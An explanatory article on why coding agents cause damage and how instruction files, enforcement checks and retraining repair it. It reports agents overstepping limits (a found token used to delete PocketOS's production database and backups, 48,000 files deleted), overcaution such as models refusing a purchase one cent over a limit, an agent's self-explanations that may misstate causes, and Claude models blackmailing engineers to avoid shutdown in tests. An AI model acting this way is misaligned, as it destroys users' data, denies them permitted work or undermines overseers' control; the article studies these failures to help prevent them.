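The agent seems to have understood the instruction. It intended to delete the test copy, as the job required, but was wrong about where the copy ended. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the same explanation. The agent believed it was obeying, so repeating "don't touch the original" in capital letters probably wouldn't have helped, and it would have had no reason to ask what the developer meant. A check for junctions before the deletion could have saved the files. An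 operating system rule that stopped the agent from changing the originals could also have saved them.

The ten successful jobs were also weak evidence that the next would be safe. Even if all the jobs had been alike, ten successes would have ruled out only failure rates above about 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. And the 11th job seems to have been different, because it required deleting a whole copy of the project.

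Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed how many files the developer lost. Other Reddit users recommended keeping a remote copy before giving an agent access to working files. Claude Code has a sandbox that limits which files its commands can reach, but Antipov says the built-in version doesn't work on Windows without WSL2, an add-on that runs Linux.

### The PocketOS database

Car-rental businesses use PocketOS's software to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live production database that PocketOS's customers depended on, along with the backups in the same storage volume. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, blamed the agent, the hosting company Railway and the wider AI industry.

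The agent was Cursor, a coding tool running Claude Opus 4.6, and the whole incident took nine seconds. While working on a routine problem in a test environment, the agent found that some login credentials didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found on disk. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, and Crane hadn't realised that it also allowed deletions.

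Crane then asked the agent to explain itself. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the agent replied "you never asked me to delete anything" and said it should have asked first or found a safer solution. The agent had also broken a rule against destructive actions without permission. According to Particle News' *AI agent wipes PocketOS database and backups in 9 seconds*, the agent said it had guessed and hadn't checked how volumes were divided between the test and live environments.

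The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* recommends caution about such details because some come from the agent itself. A language model asked why it did something can give a plausible explanation that doesn't match the actual cause. Railway also described the deletion and the use of the token, but the claim that the agent guessed depends on the agent's own account.

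The accounts also differ on who was responsible for the access. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* describes PocketOS as allowing the agent to work with production-level access, while Crane says the company didn't know how much the token permitted. Both can be accurate, since PocketOS may have left powerful access available to the agent without deciding to grant it.

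Early reports overstated the permanent loss. Crane first wrote that three months of reservations were gone, because the last usable backup was three months old. During an outage of more than 30 hours, rental businesses reconstructed their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the database, and Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, reported that PocketOS had all its data back.

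Abdelwahab also explained the weakness that Railway had repaired. Someone who deleted a volume through the company's website had 48 hours to undo it, but when a program sent the same request through the API, the interface for software, the volume was deleted at once. Railway changed the API to allow the same 48 hours. gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive had initially replied that such a deletion should not be possible and that "We have evals for this". Those evals, or tests, had not prevented the agent from using an older route without the delay.

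The repair resembles the undo button that Rohin Shah proposed in 2020. It protects customers from their own mistakes as well as from an agent that misreads a request, guesses badly or ignores a rule. But somebody has to notice the deletion within two days, and the delay doesn't help if an agent writes wrong data into a database without deleting the volume.

### Which of these were misunderstandings

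The table sorts the four incidents by cause. An incident can have more than one, and the entries for Baude's notes are especially uncertain.

| Incident | Misread instruction | Conflicting instructions | Wrong belief about files or systems | Access beyond what the task needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public pull request | Possible | Yes | No sign | No, but a restriction failed |
| Professor's notes | Possible, but little sign | No sign | Possible | Yes |
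| 48,000 files | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| PocketOS | No | No | Probable | Yes |

Clearer wording, such as a statement that the Slack instruction overrode the contest's, might have prevented the public pull request. It probably wouldn't have saved the 48,000 files or the PocketOS database, since both agents already had clear instructions against the harm they caused. The PocketOS case is partly one of disobedience, because the agent took a destructive step without the permission its rules required.

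Two accidents from August 2026 also seem to have had little to do with language. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes another loss to a variable collision, a programming error in which two uses of the same name interfere with each other.

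Tighter permissions would have limited the damage in three of the four main incidents, even if nobody had worked out the cause. Claude could have corrected old notes without permission to delete Baude's syllabus, and a token for managing domains could have worked without permission to delete a database. But permissions can't prevent misunderstandings within the work an agent is supposed to do. For example, an agent with permission to edit a web page can still build infinite scroll for someone who wanted page numbers.

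### What a single case can prove

One reliable report is enough to show that a kind of failure can happen. If the report also explains the mechanism, other people can look for the same weakness in their own systems. For example, a team that reads about the junctions can put one in a disposable test folder and see whether its agent's clean-up script follows it. The team wouldn't know to try that from the total number of failures in a large study.

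A case report doesn't show how often a failure happens, because nobody knows how many similar jobs went well. In the coding-session logs, hard-to-reverse damage occurred about once per 1,900 sessions. At that rate, a million sessions would produce about 530 cases, and the press might report one of them or none. A few headlines a month are therefore compatible with a wide range of failure rates. Wider use alone could also increase the number of headlines, even if agents were becoming safer.

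The press also favours failures that are sudden, damaging and easy to describe. A deleted syllabus meets all three criteria, and the story is more appealing when the agent's output admits the error. A program that leaves a few customers out of a monthly total because the agent misread "active customers" is less newsworthy, and its owner may never notice. Misread requests were common in the coding-session logs, so their near-absence from these four incidents probably reflects which failures get reported more than which failures occur.

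The first account of an incident can also be wrong about the cause. One developer publicly accused Claude Code of repeatedly destroying unsaved changes, then traced the problem to a bug in a tool the developer had built. Readers usually have only the affected person's description and the agent's explanation, and both may be written within hours of the loss. OpenAI had much better records of its model's behaviour, but it chose which incidents to publish.

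The four incidents led to different repairs. OpenAI could retrain its model and monitor it, and Railway could change how deletion worked for all its customers. Baude and the developer on Reddit could do neither, but users in their position can keep better backups, restrict what the agent can access, or write down a rule for it, though it may not follow the rule.

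## Written rules as repairs: how they accumulate and whether they work

Developers who build products on language models frequently write and revise rules. Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting in the Wild*, collected 1,262 changes to prompts in 243 open-source projects. Additions made up 30.1 percent of the edits and removals 8.8 percent. Developers added instructions and constraints that steer a model's behaviour almost four times as often as they removed them.

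Most of these edits accompanied new features rather than bug fixes, and developers rarely recorded the reason for them. Of 931 messages describing saved changes, 204 mentioned the prompt, and only 62 gave any detail. A typical message was "Update prompts".

Some edits made a prompt contradict itself. One developer told a model to write code in chunks of 150 lines but left in a later line asking for the next 400. The researchers confirmed 15 contradictions. They also tried to check whether edits had worked, but only seven of 101 projects had usable tests or example inputs. The model's replies changed as intended in four of the seven, stayed the same in two and changed in an unintended way in one.

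Rules for coding agents have a clearer connection to repair. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 99 practitioners, and 78 percent said they had changed rules to correct an AI system's errors. They typically added a new prohibition instead of editing an existing rule. The study also examined 1,540 rule changes in 83 projects. These look more constructive, because the two largest groups expanded or enriched the context given to the agent. The two results can both be true if the project data show what developers changed and the survey shows why. For example, a developer might add a description of an old billing module because an agent has just broken it.

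### Why deleting a rule is harder than adding one

*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) followed 247,694 instructions in the instruction files of 1,867 projects. The number of instructions in a file grew by 226 percent on average over its recorded history. Mass rewrites, which removed at least three-quarters of a file at once, accounted for two-thirds of the deleted instructions. In 52 files followed through a rewrite, growth averaged 4.8 percent per saved change afterward, compared with 2.8 percent before.

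A developer who adds a rule has just seen a failure and can rerun the task to see whether the rule helps. The rule's drawbacks are small and spread over all later tasks. A developer who considers deleting an old rule sees no failure, either because the rule is preventing one or because it never did anything. If the failure used to occur once in 1,000 tasks, the developer would have to run about 3,000 tasks without the rule and see no failures to be 95% confident that the failure rate is now lower (the statistical "rule of three").

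Overlapping rules make the test harder still. If a file contains both "never delete a file without asking" and "ask before any destructive action", the failure may return only when both rules are removed. A thorough test would have to try combinations of rules. The median file in Chakrabarti's data ended up with 39 instructions, which have about 550 billion possible subsets. Someone who remembers why a rule exists can avoid most of this work by rerunning the task that prompted it.

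Chakrabarti turns this into a model in which a maintainer deletes a rule only if its reason is still recoverable and the rule is unnecessary. The chance of deleting a rule of age *a* is then roughly

h(a) ≈ e^(−ba) × s(a)

where the first factor is the chance that the reason is recoverable and s(a) is the chance that the rule is unnecessary. Age is the number of saved changes since somebody added the rule. The fitted value of b is 0.222, which means that the first factor halves about every three changes. Because the chances shrink so quickly, they add up to a finite total, and the model predicts that about three-quarters of rules would never be deleted individually.

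The data fit this account better than some others. Older rules disappear more slowly than newer ones, whereas they would be expected to disappear faster if developers mostly deleted rules that had become outdated. Developers also deleted their own rules 1.33 times as often as other people's. This evidence is indirect, since nobody measured what the maintainers remembered.

An experiment tested the remedy of recording the reason beside each rule. One model maintained a prompt for another over 51 rounds, without being told the requirements for the second model's answers. Without comments, the prompt ended up with 211 percent more instructions than it needed. When the maintaining model could leave comments with its reasons, the excess was 1.4 percent. Both prompts met only 44 percent of the hidden requirements, so the comments kept the prompt short but didn't make it more effective. In the real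 files, only 0.9 percent of instructions recorded a reason.

### One repository and 118 failures

Counting rules doesn't show whether failures return. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) tracked both the number of rules and the return of failures for six weeks, until 15 October 2026, in a personal repository for job applications, language study and administrative deadlines. Three agent tools edited the repository daily. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's policy was to log every repeatable failure with its repair, which produced a ledger of 118 entries.

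The repairs consisted of 23 written rules, 38 pieces of code (such as hooks and automatic checks), and 57 direct corrections to the affected document or record. A direct correction fixes the damage but does not prevent a repeat. The table shows whether the same kind of failure happened again.

| Kind of failure | Failures | Returned | Stayed away | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated documentation | 48 | 13 | 0 | 35 |
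| Wrong fact stated by an agent | 20 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Fault in the agent software or its provider | 14 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Conflicts between simultaneous edits or copies | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Destructive or risky action | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Broken rule | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Risk to secrets or privacy | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Malformed output or crash | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Other | 14 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 118 | 39 | 8 | 71 |

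The failure returned in 83 percent of the 47 decided cases, but this isn't the share of repairs that didn't work. A return counted immediately, whereas a failure counted as gone only after at least seven days without returning. In 53 of the undecided cases, the study ended before seven days had passed. The totals also combine rules and code with direct corrections, which weren't meant to prevent later failures.

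The history of the outdated documentation is more informative. On 24 September, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a check for files that must change together. Counts of skills (instruction files for particular tasks) and scripts were the next to be found outdated, which led to new checks on 3 October. References to renamed or retired scripts followed and were fixed on 9 October. On 14 October, two full audits by language models found 38 more outdated statements. Each check stopped the pattern it described, but a new kind of outdated statement appeared within one to nine days. In terms of the earlier calculation, each repair removed only a small family of failures.

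The main instruction file grew from 916 words to 3,543 in two weeks, until Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a check that limited its size. The file then shrank, but mostly because rules moved to other files. The total across all files rose from 4,921 words to 17,366 before a manual clean-up cut it to 11,877. Three weeks later it had risen to 15,122.

The repairs made in code had side effects too. A hook blocked 13 of 19 commands to delete whole folders and all four attempts to overwrite shared history, but it also blocked a harmless edit that quoted a forbidden command. It would have missed one destructive command if the agent had typed an extra option first. A background process meant to keep copies of the repository up to date caused conflicts while agents were working.

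One person owns this repository, designed it, wrote most of the repairs and settled disagreements over how to classify the failures. Most of the entries aren't misread instructions. The large share of outdated documentation depends on when somebody looked, because 35 of those 48 entries came from the audits on a single day.

### Replaying five failures

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi then tested whether five of the repairs still mattered. For each failure, one copy of the repository had the files from just before the repair, and a second copy was identical except that it included the repair. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted the original task three times in each copy.

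| Past failure | Repair | Failures without the repair | Failures with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving outdated counts after adding a skill | Automatic check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoting a decision that had since changed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Using a long dash in a cover letter | Automatic check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Wiping unsaved notes with a reset command | Hook | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
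| Greatly overestimating how long a task takes | Written rule | Agent declined | Agent declined |

The check on counts rejected the agent's first attempt and listed the wrong numbers, and the agent corrected them. But with so few runs, a split this extreme would occur one time in ten even if the check had no effect.

Three of the other failures never happened. The newer model may no longer make these mistakes, but three clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 63 percent. Both copies of the prompt in the cover-letter test banned long dashes, so the test couldn't show whether the ban was still necessary. In the reset test, the agent never tried the dangerous command, so the hook had nothing to block. Only the test about changed decisions removed a written rule and still put the agent in the situation the rule was for. The original failures had also occurred with other models, so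 a change of model isn't the only possible explanation.

The fifth test failed because another rule told the agent to stop non-essential work when a deadline was close. The old copies listed deadlines that looked close given the computer's current date, so the agent declined the task in all six runs. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did attempt the task, but it gave two bad estimates out of three both with and without the rule about time estimates.

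All 30 runs on Sonnet 5.5 took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. At that price, a team could afford to rerun the task behind each old rule whenever it changes models, if it has kept a record of the task. Detecting rare failures would take many more runs.

### Whether instruction files improve the work

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four combinations of agent and model with and without instruction files. They used 300 established tasks and 138 new ones from projects whose developers had written such files. Model-generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 percent on the first set and 2 percent on the second, while the developers' own files raised it by 2.4 percent. None of these differences in success rate was statistically significant, but the generated files increased costs by 20 to 23 percent.

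The files did affect how the agents worked. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and less than once in 100 tasks when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files, which helps to explain the cost. Many instruction files included an overview of the project, but these overviews didn't help agents find the relevant code any sooner.

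Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, obtained a more favourable result. They had OpenAI's Codex agent repeat 124 small changes from ten projects, with and without the instruction file. The median time fell from 98.6 seconds to 70.3 with the file, and the median amount of text the model generated fell by 17 percent. They didn't test whether the resulting code was correct.

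In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) tried to resolve the disagreement with 288 runs on up to 17 tasks. The agents received either no instruction file, the whole file with every prompt, or a set of topic files to read when needed. The table shows how often their code passed hidden tests.

| Guidance | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Whole file with every prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
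| Topic files to read when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

These differences are well within chance, but the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. By Khatri's calculation, it would have detected even a 30-point difference only 57 percent of the time. In one failure that came close to passing, the agent's code was supposed to renew a login before it expired, but instead it waited for an error and then tried again. Nothing in the instruction file would have prevented this, because the error was in the agent's choice of design, not its knowledge of the project.

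One project's file did usefully warn that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7, and the average time fell by about a quarter. This result came from only five tasks, and Khatri noticed it after the experiment. But it fits the results of Lulla and colleagues, since the file saved time without making the code more correct.

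Khatri suggests that earlier studies disagreed because they used different agents, and a task that is borderline for one agent can be trivial or impossible for another. This can't be the whole explanation. Khatri describes the agents that Gloaguen and colleagues tested as Claude-family, but their study also tested Codex with two OpenAI models. With GPT-5.2, developers' files increased the average cost per task from 38 to 54 cents, although the margins of error were wide. Lulla and colleagues saw savings with a closely related model.

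The choice of tasks and measures probably matters as much. Lulla and colleagues used code changes of at most 100 lines and selected instruction files that covered a project's conventions and structure. They emphasised the median run, but a few expensive runs can raise the average cost without moving the median much. A file that saves the agent some searching on a small job could also make a larger job longer by requiring extra tests.

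None of these experiments tested whether a rule had stopped the failure that prompted it. Their hidden tests check whether a program works, and a rule such as "ask before deleting anything" can be valuable without raising test scores. To judge rules as repairs, researchers have to measure whether agents follow them.

### How often agents follow a rule

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) measured how often a coding agent follows a written rule, using a one-line rule that no agent would follow by accident. The instruction file required Claude Code to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "@tracked". Without the file, the comment appeared in none of 1,669 functions. With the file, compliance in the main experiment was usually between 60 and 68 percent.

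Across 1,650 sessions, McMillan varied the file's length, the position of the rule, the number of instruction files and whether another file contradicted the rule. None of these made a detectable difference. Compliance was 60.0 percent with a 25-line file and 64.0 percent with a 500-line one. It was 64.1 percent when a second file told the agent not to put such comments inside functions, and 63.7 percent without that contradiction.

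This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that compliance dropped when a prompt stated many requirements. But they checked compliance with every requirement, while McMillan lengthened the file with ordinary guidance and checked compliance with a single simple rule. Agents might still follow that rule in a longer file but neglect others.

The kind of work mattered much more than the layout of the file. Compliance was 84 percent when the agent built a button and 45 percent when it reorganised an existing sidebar. Compliance also tended to fall during a session, with the odds dropping by about 5.6 percent for each further function. At a steady rate, that would take an agent from 68 percent to 54 percent over ten functions, though the pattern differed between tasks and McMillan found it only while exploring the data. Even so, a developer who tries out a new rule on a short task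 may overestimate how well it works.

In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) checked rules in real projects against the changes agents had made there. A language model wrote a script to test each rule. Of the 2,053 rules with at least one relevant change, agents always followed 54.4 percent, never followed 37.3 percent, and sometimes followed the other 8.3 percent.

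Part of this split comes from small samples, since the median rule had only three relevant changes and a quarter of the rules had just one. But chance alone wouldn't produce it. If agents had followed every rule 60 percent of the time, only about 6 percent of rules with three changes would show no compliance. Many rules therefore seem either to work or not to work in a given project, and a developer could find some of the useless ones by checking a few changes.

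Faulty scripts could exaggerate the split. People checked 94 of the scripts and found that only 71 percent tested the rule correctly. Some treated an example in the rule as a literal requirement, so they would report a violation every time. The method also leaves out many rules about process. For example, "run the linter" is a clear instruction, but the finished code doesn't show whether the agent ran this program, which checks code for style and common errors.

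### Turning advice into enforcement

A program can enforce some rules that an agent may overlook. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a tool that turns an instruction file into such programs. A language model first rewrites each rule so that it makes sense on its own. For example, "Use pytest", under the headings "Backend" and "Testing", becomes a rule about backend tests only. The tool then generates a check that intercepts commands, scans the code or examines how parts of the project depend on one another. If a rule forbids a command, the check blocks the command and shows the agent the rule. For principles that need judgement, another model issues a warning instead.

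Sharma compared three conditions on 300 programming tasks from 12 projects. The share of final changes with no violations was 67.0 percent with the instruction file alone, 88.3 percent with the executable checks and up to five rounds of correction, and 50.3 percent when a second model criticised the work instead. The last figure is doubtful because Sharma reports identical results for that condition under the executable checks and under the critic's own verdicts.

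The improvement to 88.3 percent is also partly a result of the test's design, because the same checks told the agent what to fix and graded the final changes. When people reviewed 384 violations that the checks had reported in existing code, they agreed with only 83 percent. Separate tests of whether the code worked provide better evidence. Agents solved 172 tasks with the checks and 159 without them, so enforcement at least didn't interfere with their work. However, the 12 instruction files were generated from existing documentation and settings, and may have been easier to enforce than files whose rules were added one by one after mistakes.

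Enforcement suits rules that agents understand but break, and such violations were the largest group of failures in the coding-session logs. It helps less with misunderstandings. Sharma leaves out underspecified rules because no program can enforce a requirement that the rule's author never stated. When a rule is ambiguous, the tool applies the strict reading. For example, given the rule "Use pnpm" (a package installer), it blocks three competing tools everywhere in the project. If the author meant only one folder, the check will enforce the wrong reading every time. But the developer can read the check or notice the blocked command and correct the rule.

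### When the rule is out of date

Enforcing a rule also does harm once the rule is wrong. Many instruction files are rarely changed after they are written. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) analysed files from a sample of 1,000 projects and found that 40.4 percent had only one recorded modification. Files written for different agents can also diverge. Of the 386 pairs of matching sections the researchers compared, 16.1 percent gave different guidance. In the location-tracking project Dawarich, for instance, one file has an instruction to check code formatting with a tool called Prettier, and the other requires a different tool, Biome.

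*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested what agents do with an outdated instruction file. Xu and Wu built 40 small projects in which the file asked for one convention while all the existing code used another. For example, the file might say to report progress with a print command, although the project had moved to a logging system. Claude Code and Codex each added a feature to every project. The agents followed the file in 90.1 percent of their choices and the code in 4.2 percent.

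Claude Code mentioned the conflict with the outdated file in 79 of its 80 runs but still usually followed the file. Codex mentioned it in only two runs. In 20 of its runs, Codex rewrote existing code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

Xu and Wu think the cause is that agents receive the instruction file as an instruction but receive the code as output from a file-reading tool. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output to defend against prompt injection. This ranking also gives an outdated sentence in the instruction file more authority than the code it once described.

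One remedy was a single sentence in the user's instruction file telling agents to follow the existing code when the documentation disagreed with it, and to report each inconsistency. Agents then followed the code in 91.4 percent of choices and rewrote none of it. All the tests passed, and the agents reported conflicts in every run, which would let a team correct the documentation.

McMillan's contradictory rule had no detectable effect, while Xu and Wu's single sentence had a large one. This is probably because McMillan added a competing instruction, whereas Xu and Wu told the agent which source should take priority. Their sentence repaired 16 kinds of conflict at once, far more than a rule about print commands could have.

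The sentence works only when the instruction file is more outdated than the code, as it was in all 40 projects. A team that has just decided to replace its print commands may update the file before changing most of the code. An agent that gives priority to existing code would then keep using print commands.

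## Retraining as a repair: whether a fix carries over to new cases

Retraining a model takes much more work than adding a sentence to an instruction file, so it is worth doing mainly if the model learns something broader than what the sentence says.

### From one failure to a training set

Suppose the company behind the coding agent hears about the deleted settings file. One case isn't enough to train on, so its staff look for similar failures in users' sessions or have a language model invent some. They need a way to score the agent, such as a program that checks whether the backup still runs, or a second model that reads the whole session. They can then train the model to imitate good responses (supervised fine-tuning), or let it attempt the tasks and reinforce whatever scores well (reinforcement learning). Finally, they test it on cases they kept out of training.

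If staff generate 1,000 variations on the settings file and set 100 aside at random for testing, those 100 will leave out the same kinds of situation as the other 900. A good score would show that the model copes with new wordings, but not that it would check before renaming a database column. To test that, staff would have to leave database cases out of the training altogether and use them only in the test.

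OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a report on a coding model's safety and abilities, describes a repair of this kind. OpenAI had noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found edits a user had made while the model was working. During reinforcement learning, it therefore had a simulated user make conflicting edits and rewarded the model for not reverting them. OpenAI also built a test of this behaviour and added instructions to the agent's prompt about clarifying such conflicts with the user.

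Developers also have to work out why the model fails. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests, for example to prevent engineers from shutting them down. The researchers concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, rather than training that accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Nearly all the relevant training had consisted of chats in which the model had no tools to use. Adding tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to those chats made the model improve faster on the tests, even though the chats never required the tools.

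### Too narrow or too broad

The table shows three things the coding agent might learn from the same training.

| Later request | Learns only the wording | Learns the family | Learns too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Remove the unused settings" | Checks for outside users | Checks for outside users | Asks permission |
| "Tidy up the config folder" | Deletes the backup's file | Checks for outside users | Asks permission |
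| "Rename this column" (an outside report reads it) | Renames it | Checks for outside users | Asks permission |
| "Delete the temporary file you just made" | Deletes it | Deletes it | Asks permission |

Suppose ten of every 1,000 such requests involve something that a program outside the project depends on. The first agent might prevent one of the ten accidents and the second eight. The third prevents all ten, but it also asks 990 needless questions. The third agent would rank first on a test of only dangerous requests. Developers therefore need to include harmless requests too, and to score whether the agent finished the work.

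### A cent over the limit

*Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) measured how far this kind of training carries over in an experiment on exceptions to rules. A friend asks you to buy flour for a birthday cake and not to pay more than $10, but the flour costs $10.01. Of the people asked, 92.3 percent said they would buy it, but language models nearly always refused. GPT-4o still refused when asked to weigh the consequences, because the friend might be upset about the extra cent. If the friend meant $10 as a rough guide, the model misunderstood the request.

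The experiment had ten scenarios, each with six degrees of exception. In one scenario, for example, the price of flour ranged from $10.01 to $25. The experiment compared 303 people in the United States with 13 models from four companies. For each of the 60 combinations, the researchers calculated the difference between the share of people who refused and the share of a model's answers that were refusals. Prompting the small model GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step reduced the average difference only from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points.

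They then fine-tuned two larger models on people's answers to a scenario, training some versions on yes-or-no verdicts alone and others on people's explanations. The table shows the average difference from people's refusal rates, in percentage points.

| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Verdicts, tested on the same scenario | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Explanations, tested on the same scenario | 15.9 | 21.9 |
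| Explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

Explanations worked much better than verdicts for GPT-4o, even though it was trained on only 50 explanations per scenario, compared with 303 verdicts. For Gemini, verdicts worked slightly better. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues suggest that a large number of verdicts can make up for the lack of explanations. But GPT-4o improved much less than Gemini when trained on the same number of verdicts, so the difference must come partly from the models or from how their suppliers fine-tune them.

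The last row matters most for repair. GPT-4o trained on explanations about one scenario, such as returns to a shirt company, also came closer to people's judgements on the other nine. Roughly 70 percent of the improvement carried over. Gemini did better on new scenarios than on the ones it had trained on, which is odd and suggests that differences of a few points in this table mean little. The researchers also checked whether the models had simply become more lenient about everything, and concluded that they hadn't.

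All the scenarios have the same form, though: a stated rule, a case that breaks it, and a yes-or-no decision. The result shows that a model can carry a lesson from one subject to another within that form, but not that it would apply the lesson while editing files, when nobody has pointed out that a rule and a request conflict. The standard of correctness is also indirect, because the participants were guessing what the friend would want.

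More flexibility could be harmful in a coding agent, because developers in the coding-session logs complained most often about agents that broke explicit limits. A model that learns to treat $10 as approximate might also treat "change only this column" as approximate, and the experiment didn't test whether this happens.

### Examples with and without reasons

Anthropic's attempts to train models not to blackmail provide some of the best evidence on what makes a repair carry over to new cases, although blackmail isn't a misunderstanding, since a model that threatens an engineer has correctly inferred that the engineer objects. Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of scenarios like those used to test for such misbehaviour, in which an AI system has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses that avoided the unethical option.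 Misbehaviour on three tests fell only from 22 percent to 15 percent.

The researchers tried again with responses that addressed the same kind of scenario but also discussed the ethics of the choice, and misbehaviour fell to about 3 percent. Both sets of responses showed the right action, and the second set still did better when the researchers made the sets equal in size, so the ethical reasoning evidently helped.

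The most efficient training material was quite different from the tests. It consisted of conversations in which a user asks for advice about a dilemma and the model gives a thoughtful answer. Training on only 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) of these conversations reduced misbehaviour to about 1 percent, the same as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment. Much of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer using the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19 percent.

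Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why their methods work, and they tested only Anthropic's models. Even so, a model that learned to act well from giving advice had to apply what it learned in conversation to its actions, which is a bigger change than going from shirts to flour.

### Detailed rules or general principles

OpenAI and Anthropic both train their models on written accounts of how to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec consists mostly of direct instructions to the model, with explanatory commentary in separate blocks. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a small set of hard rules that nobody can override and a larger set of defaults that users or developers can change. Anthropic's constitution puts more weight on explaining what the company wants and why, and leaves more to the model's judgement.

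Rules are easier to check than broad principles. A program can determine whether an agent reverted a user's edit, but "respect other people's work" needs a judge that understands what respect requires. Anthropic had this difficulty when it used a preference model, which predicts the answers people will prefer, to select training examples for the blackmail problem. The selected examples worked even worse than those chosen by a simpler filter. Kutasov and colleagues think the preference model was poor at judging how an AI system should behave in those situations. With rules, users also know what to expect, and when a rule produces a bad result, the people who wrote it know which sentence to change.

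The argument for teaching a model the reasons behind rules is that no author foresees every case. A rule against reverting a user's edits doesn't cover a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that holds the user's only copy of some work. A model that has learned why the edits matter might protect the machine too. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary from 2025, goes further, arguing that a purely rule-based approach "seems doomed" as AI becomes more capable.

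Neither company uses its approach exclusively. OpenAI tells its models to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as the letter. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company taught that model the Model Spec through many varied examples, hoping to develop judgement that carries over to new situations. Anthropic's researchers consider direct training sensible for a narrow fault, such as a weakness to one trick for getting round a model's safeguards.

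The experiments so far support adding reasons to examples more than replacing rules with principles. Kutasov and colleagues compared examples with and without reasons, and had the impression that teaching principles and examples together worked best. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues compared verdicts with explanations, and got opposite results from their two models. Neither group compared a detailed rulebook with a statement of principles.

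Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used a design that allows such a comparison in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They first trained each model on artificial documents about a particular specification of good behaviour, then gave all the models the same examples. The models could still adopt different values depending on which specification they had read about, so the same repair can have different effects on different models. Kutasov and colleagues also found that documents can have an effect without examples of the failure. After training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI, a model's blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, though few of the stories resembled the tests.

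### Destructive actions before and after training

OpenAI's system cards show how the repair for conflicting edits held up over several models. The scores below are from the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and run from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The last two columns cover difficult clean-up tasks, in which an agent has to undo its own changes after a long session while leaving the user's intact.

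| Model | Avoiding destructive actions | Undoing its own changes perfectly | Preserving the user's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex, the model trained with the simulated user, cut failures on the first test from 24 to 12 percent. But it did worse than its predecessor on the clean-up tasks. It also preserved less of the user's work, which suggests that the problem wasn't just too much caution about undoing things. What it learned about conflicting edits doesn't seem to have carried over to this closely related job. OpenAI then trained its agents specifically on clean-up tasks, and GPT-5.5 did much better.

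Training may not account for all of the improvement on the first test. OpenAI later explained that it had tested earlier models with extra prompts urging caution, and trained GPT-5.6 to do without them. The main version, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 in the same comparison. A second measure also requires the agent to complete the task correctly, which matters because an agent can avoid overwrites by doing nothing. Both models scored 0.44 on that measure.

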